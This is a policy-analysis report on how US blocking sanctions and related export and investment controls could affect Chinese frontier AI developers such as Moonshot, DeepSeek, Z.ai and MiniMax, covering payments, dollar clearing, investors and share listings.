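# What a Frontier AI Developer Depends On That Blocking Sanctions Can Reach

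## What do blocking sanctions forbid, and what does a frontier AI lab run on?

Under blocking sanctions, the United States government freezes the property of a named person or company and forbids Americans to deal with the target. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers these sanctions, and lawyers call naming a target a designation. Presidents have used them mostly against terrorist groups, arms traders, drug traffickers, and the banks and state companies of hostile governments. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions against Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. A frontier AI developer, or "lab", relies on outside suppliers for nearly everything it uses, from bank transfers to processors. How badly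 a designation would hurt it depends on which of those things Americans supply, or can stop others from supplying, and on what replacements the lab could find.

### Whom blocking binds, and to what

US persons must comply with blocking sanctions. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American researcher in Beijing is a US person, and so is a Chinese engineer during a visit to San Francisco. An American company's foreign-incorporated subsidiary usually is not a US person, but the parent company generally may not approve or support a deal that it could not do itself.

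Under the standard terms of US Treasury announcements, any property of the target that is in the United States or held by US persons must be frozen and reported to OFAC. The owner keeps title but cannot sell, withdraw or use the asset without permission. OFAC's regulations define "property and interests in property" broadly, to include bank balances, shares, debts, patents, leases, services and contracts of every kind. An interest may be partial, future or contingent. An American customer's unpaid bill to a lab is therefore the lab's property, as is the lab's contract with an American cloud provider.

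This is why services fall under the ban along with goods. An American firm that renews a designated lab's software subscription, answers its support requests or insures its office is dealing in a contract in which the lab has an interest, and it needs a licence to go on, even though nothing crosses a border. Nor does it help to work for nothing, since the usual prohibition covers services for the benefit of a blocked person whether or not anyone pays for them. (Most programmes exempt some exchanges of published information, which matters for research and code.)

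A company is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies, even if no list names it. The 2 November issue of Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a recent case. Extreme Networks, an American company, agreed to a $1.53 million settlement with OFAC over exports to a Russian missile manufacturer between 2018 and 2022. OFAC did not designate the manufacturer by name until 2022, but it was already blocked because a sanctioned state arms company owned most of it. If a lab were blocked, its subsidiaries in Singapore or London would be blocked for the same reason.

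OFAC can relax any of this by licence. A specific licence goes to one applicant for one purpose. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. The most common kind gives the target's business partners a period to wind down their dealings. OFAC's *General License GG* (2026), issued when the agency designated a law firm over Iranian shipping in October, is typical. It allows whatever is "ordinarily incident and necessary" to ending a transaction, for about a month. Any money due to the blocked firm must go into a blocked account, so the firm does not get paid. General licences can also make large exceptions for policy reasons. Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026) describes one, from the same month, that permits trade in Russian diesel until April 2027, even where companies blocked under the Russia programme take part. The severity of a designation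 therefore depends a good deal on the licences that come with it.

### How the effect spreads to foreigners

These duties don't bind a bank in Dubai or a chip broker in Hong Kong if the deal involves no American, no US territory and no dollars that pass through a US bank. The US government instead threatens such foreigners with secondary sanctions, which penalize them for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal has no American element.

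The penalty is often another designation. The U.S. Treasury has blocked JP Oriental, a Hong Kong company, for shipping goods to a sanctioned company over several years. In September 2026 it designated a large group of Iranian airlines, as well as support companies in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Turkey, Malaysia and Kazakhstan with links to one Iranian carrier, Mahan Air (National Law Review, *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup*, 2026). Banks risk losing access to the American financial system. This spring, in a warning about small independent refineries in China, OFAC said it was ready to use secondary sanctions against foreign banks that keep supporting Iran's oil trade (ABA Banking Journal, *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control*, 2026).

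A designation exposes foreign banks to secondary sanctions only if there is a legal basis for them. The May 2026 executive order on Cuba, for example, authorises secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for anyone blocked under it, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Expands Cuba Sanctions And Updates Iran Sanctions* (2026). In August the U.S. Treasury expanded the Iran-related conduct that can trigger secondary sanctions to cover five sectors, including technology. Washington appears to have issued no comparable order for Chinese AI companies. If it designated a lab, foreign banks and suppliers would behave very differently depending on whether such an order came with the designation.

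Blocking differs from the Entity List, though news reports often conflate them. The Entity List is an export control run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods, software or technology subject to US export rules must first get a licence. This requirement applies wherever the item is, so it binds a Malaysian reseller of American chips as well as the American manufacturer. A BIS rule in the Federal Register, covering a Chinese organisation connected with quantum technology, takes the usual strict form, requiring a licence for every item subject to the rules, with a presumption that BIS will refuse. But the Entity List does not freeze assets, and a listed company can keep a bank account in New York, sell shares to American investors and pay American lawyers, none of which a blocked company can do without a licence. Blocking,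 however, does not directly bind the Malaysian reseller if no US person or dollar is involved.

### The designations of October 2026

Blocking sanctions have come closest to China's AI developers in a case about stolen trade secrets. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A San Francisco jury had convicted Ding in January of taking Google's AI secrets while he secretly worked with two companies in China. The judge later dismissed the economic espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. One of the five entities is Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023 and which built software for training AI models. The other four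 are MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator, and three affiliates.

Lu Qi, a former senior executive at Microsoft and then Baidu, built MiraclePlus out of the Chinese branch that the American incubator Y Combinator had abandoned. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and complains that the sanctions came without prior communication, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The jury's verdict does not settle this dispute, because it concerned Ding and not his alleged backers. A designation is an administrative act, so the government does not have to prove its case in court first.

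The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which dates from early 2023. Steptoe notes that the government had never before used it against Chinese entities. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five measures against each of the MiraclePlus funds. The first blocks all the fund's property and forbids all transactions with it, except the importation of goods. The second bars US financial institutions from lending it more than $10 million in any 12 months. The third and fourth forbid, within US jurisdiction, foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers in which the fund has any interest. The fifth bars US persons from investing in significant amounts of its equity or debt.

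Most of this is redundant. If Americans may not transact with a fund at all, an American bank cannot lend it $5 million, even if the second measure alone would allow the loan. The measures overlap because the statute requires the president to choose at least five from a menu of twelve. For the same reason, the funds appear on OFAC's Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List and not on the better-known list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN), which includes most blocked parties. Someone who checked only the SDN list would miss the funds, even though they are subject to the same freeze.

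The exception for goods lets Americans still import physical products from a blocked entity. It is of no use to a venture fund and would be of little use to a lab, which sells access to software over a network. Two general licences soften the measures somewhat. The first carries over whatever the Treasury's existing sanctions rules on cyberattacks authorise or exempt, such as legal representation. The second gives anyone doing business with the designated entities alleged to have invested in Zhisuan three months, until 19 January 2027, to wind down their dealings. It does not cover Zhisuan itself, the company accused of the theft, as Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) notes, so anyone doing business with Zhisuan had to stop at once.

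The sanctions are more likely to hurt MiraclePlus through its portfolio companies than through a freeze on its funds' assets. Two of the funds are named "Miracle Plus RMB Fund" I and II, which suggests that they raise and invest renminbi, and such funds may have little in the United States to freeze. But according to The Straits Times, two companies that MiraclePlus has backed are considering a Hong Kong listing, SiliconFlow, whose platform runs AI models for customers, and the robot maker AgiBot. Neither is blocked unless blocked persons own at least half of it, and incubators normally hold far less. Even so, an American bank that helped sell the shares would have to ensure that no money or service went to a MiraclePlus fund, and it might well decide that the fee was not worth the risk. MiraclePlus is trying to have the sanctions lifted.

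### Threats against the labs themselves

Zhisuan was a small start-up, not a frontier lab. Washington has so far threatened the leading Chinese developers more than it has acted against them. One of them is DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models unsettled American technology shares in early 2025. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a committee of several US agencies had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List the year before, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Entity List is an export control, so a listing would not have affected DeepSeek's bank accounts.

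Bessent went further in July. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone may download, and a White House official accused the company of training it on the outputs of a model made by the American lab Anthropic. Bessent then wrote that he was considering both a trade blacklisting and sanctions, as AsiaOne reported; the Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded". PAIPA could be a basis for such a step, but it requires a significant theft of trade secrets, and whether learning from a model's answers qualifies is legally unsettled. The Treasury also has other powers, and has already used an executive order on malicious cyber activity to block Shanghai Heiying, a Chinese technology company, over its links to a man under the same sanctions.

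A series of narrower measures followed. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's products removed from all federal civilian computer systems. According to the 26 October issue of Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the order also covers tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code. In November BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026) cites press reports, unconfirmed by the company, that Moonshot then cancelled a $150 million contract for computing power in Indonesia. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which all develop their own models, have been on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" since June, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S.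 Companies* (2026). That list mainly affects government contracts and does not freeze property.

As of late November 2026, the United States appears not to have blocked any Chinese frontier lab. The closest precedent is Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that also builds language models. It has been under blocking sanctions since 2022 because it is a Russian bank, not because of its AI.

The United States is probably holding back for diplomatic reasons. Washington and Beijing have extended their trade truce to January 2027, and China responded to the October designations within a week by publishing draft rules that would let it penalise foreigners for stealing Chinese trade secrets. The delay is hard to attribute to reluctance at the Treasury. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes Treasury Secretary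 Bessent pressing a reluctant Commerce Department for tougher export controls, and BIS attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Blocking is the one tool in this field that Bessent can use without Commerce, and he has not used it on a lab. If diplomacy explains the delay, a designation could come soon after the truce lapsed or broke down.

### What a lab runs on

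A frontier lab's needs from outside fall under six heads.

- Payments: a lab collects fees from customers and pays suppliers, often across borders. In October 2026 Moonshot was charging $2 for each million tokens (fragments of text) that customers fed into its newest model and $10 for each million that the model produced.
- Investors: labs seldom cover the cost of training from revenue. In July Moonshot was preparing a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, to come before a Hong Kong listing, as Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, reported.
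- Cloud and software services: these include rented servers, code hosting, programming tools and ordinary office software, and American companies sell a large share of them.
- Chips: specialised processors supply the computing power, or compute, that a lab needs first to train a model and then to answer its users. A lab can own chips or use somebody else's over a network.
- Published research, code and model weights: every lab builds on papers, open-source software and models that others have released for anyone to download.
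- Staff: the researchers and engineers who know how to do the work are few, and some of those at foreign labs are US citizens or permanent residents.

Two tests apply to each of these inputs. The first is reach, meaning whether US law or US pressure can cut the input off. Reach is greatest where the supplier is a US person, who must stop supplying the lab or break the law. It is weaker where the supplier is foreign and Washington would have to pressure it into stopping, and there is none where the lab already has a copy of the input on its own machines. The second test is replaceability, meaning how soon the lab could find a substitute, how good it would be and what it would cost.

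An input can fail one test and pass the other. A dollar account in New York is entirely within reach of sanctions, but a lab whose customers pay in renminbi might hardly miss it. Losing an input slows a lab down only if the input fails both tests, so a long list of things that American companies would have to stop selling is weak evidence by itself that sanctions would slow a lab. A lab that has warning can also look for substitutes before it needs them. MiraclePlus says that it had no warning, whereas Moonshot has known since July 2026 that the Treasury was considering sanctions.

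## What happens to a lab's payments when it loses dollar clearing?

A designated lab could no longer make or receive ordinary dollar payments, even when both parties are in Asia. Dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments between banks, normally runs through accounts at banks in the United States, and those banks must obey blocking sanctions whoever their customers are. The damage depends on how much of the lab's money crosses borders in dollars and whether its Chinese banks would keep serving it in other currencies.

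### One payment, from Beijing to Malaysia

Suppose a lab in Beijing owes a data centre in Malaysia $2 million for rented servers. The lab has a dollar account at a Chinese bank, and the data centre has one at a Malaysian bank. Each bank keeps dollars in a correspondent account at a bank in New York.

The Chinese bank deducts $2 million from the lab's account and sends a payment order to its correspondent bank in New York, almost certainly over SWIFT. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes SWIFT as a Belgian cooperative whose network links some 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT carries only the message. The money moves when the New York bank takes $2 million from the Chinese bank's correspondent account and sends it to the New York bank where the Malaysian bank has a correspondent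 account. It can use Fedwire, a Federal Reserve system that settles every payment separately, or CHIPS, a private system that offsets payments against one another so that banks need less cash. The second New York bank then credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the data centre.

If a designated lab sends a $2 million rent payment through New York, the first bank there to receive it has to stop it. The bank's software compares the names in the payment order with OFAC's lists. Once the bank holds money in which a blocked person has an interest, it may not complete the payment or send the money back. It must move the $2 million into a blocked account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The lab loses the use of the money and still owes the rent. The New York branch of a Chinese bank would also have to block and report the payment.

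OFAC enforces the duty to report blocked assets even when the sums are small. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes the case of Gracetown, an American firm that handled 24 payments totaling $31,250 for a company ultimately owned by the sanctioned Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. The firm also failed to report blocked assets for more than 45 months.

However, few of a designated lab's payments would reach New York, because the Chinese bank can also check OFAC's lists and would probably refuse the order in Beijing.

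A dollar payment through Hong Kong is easier to hide than one through New York, but a bank that knowingly sent it would run much the same legal risk. Hong Kong has its own dollar clearing system, USD CHATS, which handled roughly $60 billion a day in 2023, and many large Chinese banks reach it through their Hong Kong subsidiaries. The system settles through HSBC, which lends the participating banks dollars during the day. They repay HSBC at the end of the day through its New York affiliate's account at the Federal Reserve. Ayres and Tsering note that the participating banks must comply with US sanctions, but that American regulators see little of the traffic as it happens.

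### How a foreign company breaks US law by using dollars

US law doesn't directly forbid the Malaysian data centre from renting servers to a designated lab, but the data centre can break US law by taking payment in dollars, because most sanctions programmes prohibit anyone, anywhere, from causing someone else to violate them. If the dollars pass through New York, an American bank has dealt in blocked property, and the companies that arranged the payment caused the violation.

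In May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian company, agreed to pay $275 million over purchases of Iranian liquefied petroleum gas. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Adani bought the gas between November 2023 and June 2025 from a Dubai trader who claimed to be supplying Omani and Iraqi gas. OFAC held that Adani should have recognized from red flags that the gas was Iranian. Buyer and seller were both foreign, and the gas never came near the United States, but Adani paid in dollars, which caused US financial institutions to process 32 payments worth about $192 million.

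The law firm Chalos & Co, in *OFAC Settles Iranian-LPG Enforcement for $275 Million*, puts the maximum penalty at $384.2 million, twice the value of the payments. The $275 million settlement also exceeded what Adani had paid for the gas. Claims Journal's *Adani Enterprises Reaches $275 Million Settlement With Treasury* (2026) reports that the Treasury presented the case as a warning to non-US companies that use the US financial system to trade in energy from high-risk regions.

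Being the payee, rather than the payer as Adani was, would not protect the data centre. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$4.38 Million Penalty for Sanctions Violations* describes a company whose subsidiary told customers in Iran, Syria and Sudan to pay into its bank account in the United Arab Emirates. OFAC maintained that an otherwise lawful foreign sale can become a violation once US financial institutions process the payment.

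A data centre operator would also find it harder than Adani did to plead ignorance, because a designated lab's name is on a public list, whereas Adani's supplier had disguised the origin of the gas. The lab could rent through a front company, but a new company that wants thousands of processors is itself a red flag. A careful operator would either refuse the lab or insist on payment in another currency.

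### Money going out and money coming in

A Chinese lab makes few payments abroad, and they are mostly large and go to other businesses. They cover imported hardware and server rentals overseas, such as the $150 million Indonesian contract that Moonshot reportedly cancelled in November. Salaries for foreign staff are smaller and usually in local currency. A lab can renegotiate its supplier contracts one at a time, and a supplier who wants the business has a reason to accept renminbi or Singapore dollars.

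The money coming in is harder to reroute, because it arrives in small sums from a great many people. When a subscriber in Brazil pays for a chatbot by credit card, the lab's payment processor sends the card details to a network such as Visa, which asks the subscriber's bank to approve the charge and later settles what the banks owe one another. Visa and Mastercard are American companies, as are the processors Stripe and PayPal, so all four would have to drop a designated lab unless a licence gave them time. A European processor could not fill the gap with ordinary cards, since it needs the same two networks. (Customers who pay through Apple's or Google's app store add another American company to the chain.)

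China's UnionPay, Alipay and WeChat Pay are widely used at home but have far fewer users elsewhere. The lab could collect money without an American network through national systems such as Brazil's Pix or India's UPI, but it would need a willing bank or agent in each country, and many would decline because it could endanger their dollar business.

The revenue at stake varies from lab to lab. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, has published the best figures. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts revenue from outside the Chinese mainland at 69.8 percent of the total in 2024 and 73.0 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 60.8 percent, or $70.8 million, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Foreign sales more than tripled from a year earlier, but the share fell because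 sales in China grew more than fivefold.

Only part of MiniMax's revenue comes from Americans. Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*, a summary of the company's prospectus, gives the United States 20.4 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and Singapore 24.3 percent. Singapore has about six million people, so its share probably includes customers who buy through companies registered there. The law would require the American share to end at once. The rest would depend on whether customers could pay without the card networks.

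Moonshot may depend on foreign customers almost as heavily, though the evidence is weaker. According to Cheng's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, the company told investors early in 2026 that its overseas revenue had passed its domestic revenue. TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge* (2026) attributed the same claim to unnamed sources. No audited figure supports the claim, and Moonshot was raising money when the TechNode article appeared, so it had a strong reason to advertise its growth.

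Z.ai, the Beijing developer formerly known as Zhipu, is less exposed. Mo, Goh and Chen reported for Reuters in early 2026 that it earned most of its revenue in China. That may have changed, because its sales have shifted to a product that foreigners can buy much more easily. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that 86.5 percent of revenue now comes from its open platform and API, through which developers pay to use its models over a network, up from 15.2 percent a year earlier. Most of its revenue used to come from installations on customers' own premises.

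Losing foreign customers would hurt MiniMax's research less than these shares suggest. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $116.6 million and spent $95.8 million serving customers, leaving a gross profit of $20.8 million. It spent $296.9 million on research and development in the same period. Even if all of that profit had come from abroad, it would have covered only 7 percent of the research spending. Investors fund most of MiniMax's research, so losing the foreign market would matter mainly if it discouraged them from investing.

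### Paying without dollars

The obvious substitute for a dollar payment is a payment in renminbi. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) settles renminbi payments between banks without using an American bank. Large banks take part directly, through accounts at China's central bank, and smaller or foreign banks go through a direct participant. If the Malaysian data centre accepted renminbi, the lab's bank could pay the data centre's bank over CIPS.

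CIPS has ample capacity for a lab's bills. Light (2025) calculates in *Turning Chinese* that it carried RMB 175 trillion (about $24.5 trillion) in 2024. Its daily average hit a record RMB 920.5 billion in March 2026, then fell to RMB 674 billion ($99 billion) in May, according to FXC Intelligence (2026), which links the peak to the American attacks on Iran. In March CIPS handled only about 36,000 payments a day, so the average payment was worth more than $3.5 million. The system therefore suits large payments such as data-centre rent, but it won't help a lab collect monthly subscriptions from individual users abroad.

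CIPS also still relied on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its payments at the end of March 2026, when it had 1,791 participating institutions, according to FXC Intelligence. This matters less for a designated lab than for a designated bank, because SWIFT's members are banks. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022, but a lab whose bank is not under sanctions can still have its payments sent. If SWIFT messaging is a problem, CIPS has its own messaging service.

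In practice, the data centre's operator also has to be willing to accept renminbi. If it buys Chinese servers or cooling equipment, it can spend the money directly. If it owes dollars to its lenders and to Nvidia's distributors, it has to exchange the renminbi, and its bank will worry that the exchange completes a dollar payment for a blocked company. The renminbi accounted for less than 3 percent of payments over SWIFT in June 2026, against 51 percent for the dollar. Many suppliers would probably charge more to cover the added difficulty, or ask for a currency that clears outside the United States, such as the euro or the ringgit.

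China has also kept up trade with Iran by using small banks that do no business in the United States and so have little to lose from American penalties. Ayres and Tsering describe regional banks that handle payments for Iranian oil, and an obscure institution called Chuxin that takes money from Chinese oil buyers and uses it to pay Chinese contractors who build infrastructure in Iran. They cite an estimate of $8.4 billion for this arrangement in 2024. The arrangement works because the money goes from one Chinese company to another, but a lab paying a Malaysian landlord would also need a bank in Malaysia, and that bank probably has American business to protect.

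Barter avoids banks altogether. Chinese car dealers, for instance, have taken grain in payment from Russian customers. A lab could in principle offer a data centre use of its models instead of rent, but few landlords could use $2 million worth of model access.

Stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, are a more serious option. They let people hold and send dollar value outside the regulated banking system, and a server broker might well accept them. But Tether, the largest issuer, freezes tokens held at addresses that OFAC has listed, and Circle, the second largest, is an American company that must comply with US sanctions. China also bans trading in cryptocurrencies, so a lab there would need Beijing to tolerate the payments. Stablecoins could cover an occasional purchase from a broker, but they seem a poor basis for a multi-year contract.

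### What Chinese banks did when Washington threatened them

All of these routes except barter and stablecoins need a bank, and the US government can threaten banks directly. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to block any foreign bank handling significant transactions for Russia's military industry, or bar it from holding correspondent accounts in the United States. In June 2024, OFAC extended the threat to banks dealing with practically anyone blocked under the main Russia programme.

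Within weeks of the order, several large Chinese banks tightened their checks on Russian business or stopped handling it, and companies in both countries complained that payments took weeks to arrive or were returned. Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures, the first year-on-year fall since mid-2022. That fall somewhat overstates the order's effect, because March 2023 was exceptionally strong.

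Using renminbi did not protect the traders. Russia had already moved much of its trade with China into renminbi, but the banks held up those payments too. They feared losing their own access to dollars, and that risk was the same whichever currency the Russian customer used. China has also refused Moscow's requests to connect CIPS to Russia's messaging system, which Ayres and Tsering attribute to the risk of secondary sanctions. They find more generally that large Chinese institutions comply when the threat is credible, while a separate set of smaller ones carries on.

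The order disrupted trade for months, but the trade recovered. Trade between China and Russia reached a record of about $245 billion in 2024. Chinese exports of the "high priority" items that Russia needs to make weapons, which the order most directly targeted, still ran at more than $300 million a month, according to customs figures that Ayres and Tsering cite. Traders had found smaller banks and middlemen, though they continued to face higher fees and longer waits.

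A big Chinese bank would give up little by dropping a single AI company, whereas Russia is one of China's larger trading partners, so the bank might comply with a threat over a lab more readily than it did over Russia. But Beijing could press a bank to keep a favoured company as a customer, and it has laws that penalise compliance with foreign sanctions. In the Russian case, many of the largest banks put their dollar business first, and smaller ones took over the work. The same would probably happen with a lab if Washington issued an order that threatened its banks. Without such an order, a Chinese bank could keep the lab's renminbi account open at little risk.

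### A lab whose bills are in renminbi

When a lab in Beijing pays its engineers, its electricity supplier or a Chinese cloud company, the money moves between Chinese banks through the central bank's domestic payment system. No US person takes part, so a designation alone would not interrupt these payments. If the lab's main bank dropped it for fear of secondary sanctions, the lab could move its account to a small bank with no American business. This would work better for domestic bills than for foreign ones, because the payees are also in China.

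If Z.ai lost dollar clearing, it would lose some foreign subscribers and find imports harder to pay for, but its payroll and most of its running costs would not be affected. Its functional currency is the renminbi. Under international accounting rules, that is the currency of the economy where a company mainly earns and spends its cash. Its bank loans, which totaled RMB 2.2 billion at the end of June 2026, are also mostly in renminbi, and it runs its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

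MiniMax is harder to judge. It also borrows mainly in renminbi, which suggests that many of its bills are in that currency. But its research spending more than doubled in a year, mainly because it bought more cloud services for training. It can keep paying for any servers it rents in China, but if it rents much of that computing power abroad, it could lose access as soon as the provider's bank refuses its payments.

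A designation would also put the dollars a lab already holds at risk. At the end of June MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and financial investments, with the cash mainly in US dollars, renminbi and Hong Kong dollars. A designation would freeze any of this held at a bank in the United States. It would not freeze a dollar deposit at a Chinese bank in Hong Kong, but the lab would find it very hard to send the money to another bank and would have to ask its own bank to exchange it for renminbi. The bank might agree, or it might wait for its lawyers to review the request. A lab that expects a designation can avoid this problem by exchanging its dollars beforehand, but it would then have fewer dollars to pay foreign suppliers.

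## Could state money replace the investors a designated lab would lose?

A leading Chinese lab could probably replace its American investors with state money, because it has few left. In October 2026, state-owned investors reportedly put more than $4 billion into DeepSeek in a single round, nearly as much as Moonshot hopes to raise from its share offering. Chinese technology groups would be much harder to replace. They have supplied more of DeepSeek's capital than the state has, and several of them do business in America that Washington could threaten.

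### Who pays for the labs now

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab for its first three years out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. He still owned nearly 90 percent of DeepSeek when it first took outside capital in mid-2026. Liang himself contributed about $3 billion of that round, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

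A second round followed within months. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reports that it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan to each round, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman gave 15 billion yuan across the two. State-owned investors supplied 2 percent of the first round and about 27 percent of the second (some 28 billion yuan). DeepSeek has not published these figures. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company registry records list many of the same investors and give their partnership 17.3 percent of the lab. The records do not show how much anyone paid. None of the investors named is American, though some of the venture firms also manage dollars for foreign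 clients.

Moonshot's backers are more mixed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* lists Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG. HSG, a venture firm, was the Chinese arm of America's Sequoia Capital and has long invested for American endowments and pension funds. In May 2026 Moonshot raised more than $2 billion from a group that included state-owned China Mobile, bringing the total it had raised to over $5.5 billion. The Standard's *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* describes a later round of $3.5 billion.

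Before going public, Z.ai raised over 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds, partly from state-owned investors, according to a prospectus summary on Webull. Caproasia also lists Alibaba, Tencent and Prosperity7, Saudi Aramco's venture fund, among Z.ai's backers. In January 2026, Z.ai raised HK$4.35 billion (about $555 million) by selling shares to the public in Hong Kong, and MiniMax raised a similar sum the same way that week. Z.ai listed under special rules for technology companies because it could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests, according to its draft listing document on HKEX.

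American investors had largely lost the ability to invest privately in these companies before Bessent threatened sanctions. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred US persons from new private investments in Chinese developers of the most compute-intensive models, though it generally exempts publicly traded shares. The rule had already closed part of the gap that Constantin (2026) describes in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, which argues that Washington restricted China's chips but not its capital. That is true only of the export controls. Americans can still invest mainly through the stock market, and a designation would block that too.

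### What happens to shares that Americans already own

Suppose an American pension fund keeps $20 million of Z.ai shares with a custodian bank in New York. If OFAC designated Z.ai, the custodian would have to freeze the shares. The pension fund could not sell or pledge them without a licence, and any dividend would go into a blocked account.

OFAC sometimes lets investors sell their shares in a company after designating it. In April 2018 it designated Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer whose shares traded in Hong Kong, and the share price fell by half in a day. A general licence gave American holders about a month to sell to non-Americans, and OFAC extended it several times. Without such a licence, they would have had to keep the shares until the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main shareholder gave up control.

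Z.ai keeps the cash it received when it issued the shares, and a frozen shareholder cannot ask for it back. The lab suffers later if it needs to sell more shares after the designation has driven down the price.

Unlike the pension fund, a venture fund such as HSG may keep its stake or sell it to another foreigner if it is organised abroad and run by people who are not US persons. Its American clients could not put new money into the lab through the fund, and any US citizens on its staff would have to stay out of decisions about the investment. The manager could probably raise replacement money from Asia or the Gulf for a lab as sought-after as Moonshot, although foreign investors would also weigh the risk to their own American business.

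### A listing without American banks

A designation would do more immediate harm to a lab that was about to sell shares. Moonshot wants to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* names Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and China International Capital Corporation (CICC) as its banks. The two American banks would have to stop work, except for anything a wind-down licence allowed. Deutsche Bank is German, but it has a large business in New York and would almost certainly leave too. CICC, a state-backed Chinese bank, could take over much of the work.

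SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, showed in 2021 that a company can go public in Hong Kong without American buyers. The Treasury barred US persons from investing in SenseTime just as it was about to price its shares. The company withdrew the offering, excluded US investors and listed before the end of the month. It raised roughly what it had planned, mostly from a small group of buyers that included Chinese state-backed funds. Blocking would be harsher than that investment ban because it would also stop American banks, lawyers and auditors from serving the blocked company. The exchange might also turn away a blocked applicant to protect its members from sanctions.

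Hong Kong listings of AI labs also rely on a few large orders. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before the public sale opens, took more than HK$2.98 billion of Z.ai's HK$4.35 billion offering, according to Conventus Law. One of them was the Chinese insurer Taikang Life (Caixin Global, 2025). A sponsor that can bring in a dozen Chinese institutions can therefore fill most of an offering of that size. This doesn't show that it could fill Moonshot's, which would be nine times as large.

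Shanghai is the obvious alternative, since American banks play little part there and the money is in renminbi. Moonshot is interested in listing there because it needs cash and Hong Kong is congested, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. Z.ai planned to issue new shares there worth 2 to 8 percent of its capital, according to Wu and Singh in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. At its market value of $83 billion at the time, that would have raised about $1.7 billion to $7 billion.

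By November, Z.ai's shares had fallen more than 85 percent from their June peak and MiniMax's were below their issue price, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. China's securities regulator had also reportedly told banks informally to pause new listings. A lab shut out of Hong Kong's market by sanctions would need that regulator to make an exception to the pause, and it might well do so for a Chinese champion targeted by the United States.

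Moonshot has meanwhile been dismantling its offshore holding company, which sanctions could also have reached. Chinese start-ups with foreign backers have often used a Cayman Islands parent company, which sells shares to foreigners and controls the Chinese business through subsidiaries or contracts. If OFAC designated the parent, the 50 percent rule would block its subsidiaries as well. The rule does not extend to a designated company's owners, so designating only the Beijing business would leave the parent unblocked, but the parent's banks and lawyers would probably treat the whole group as blocked.

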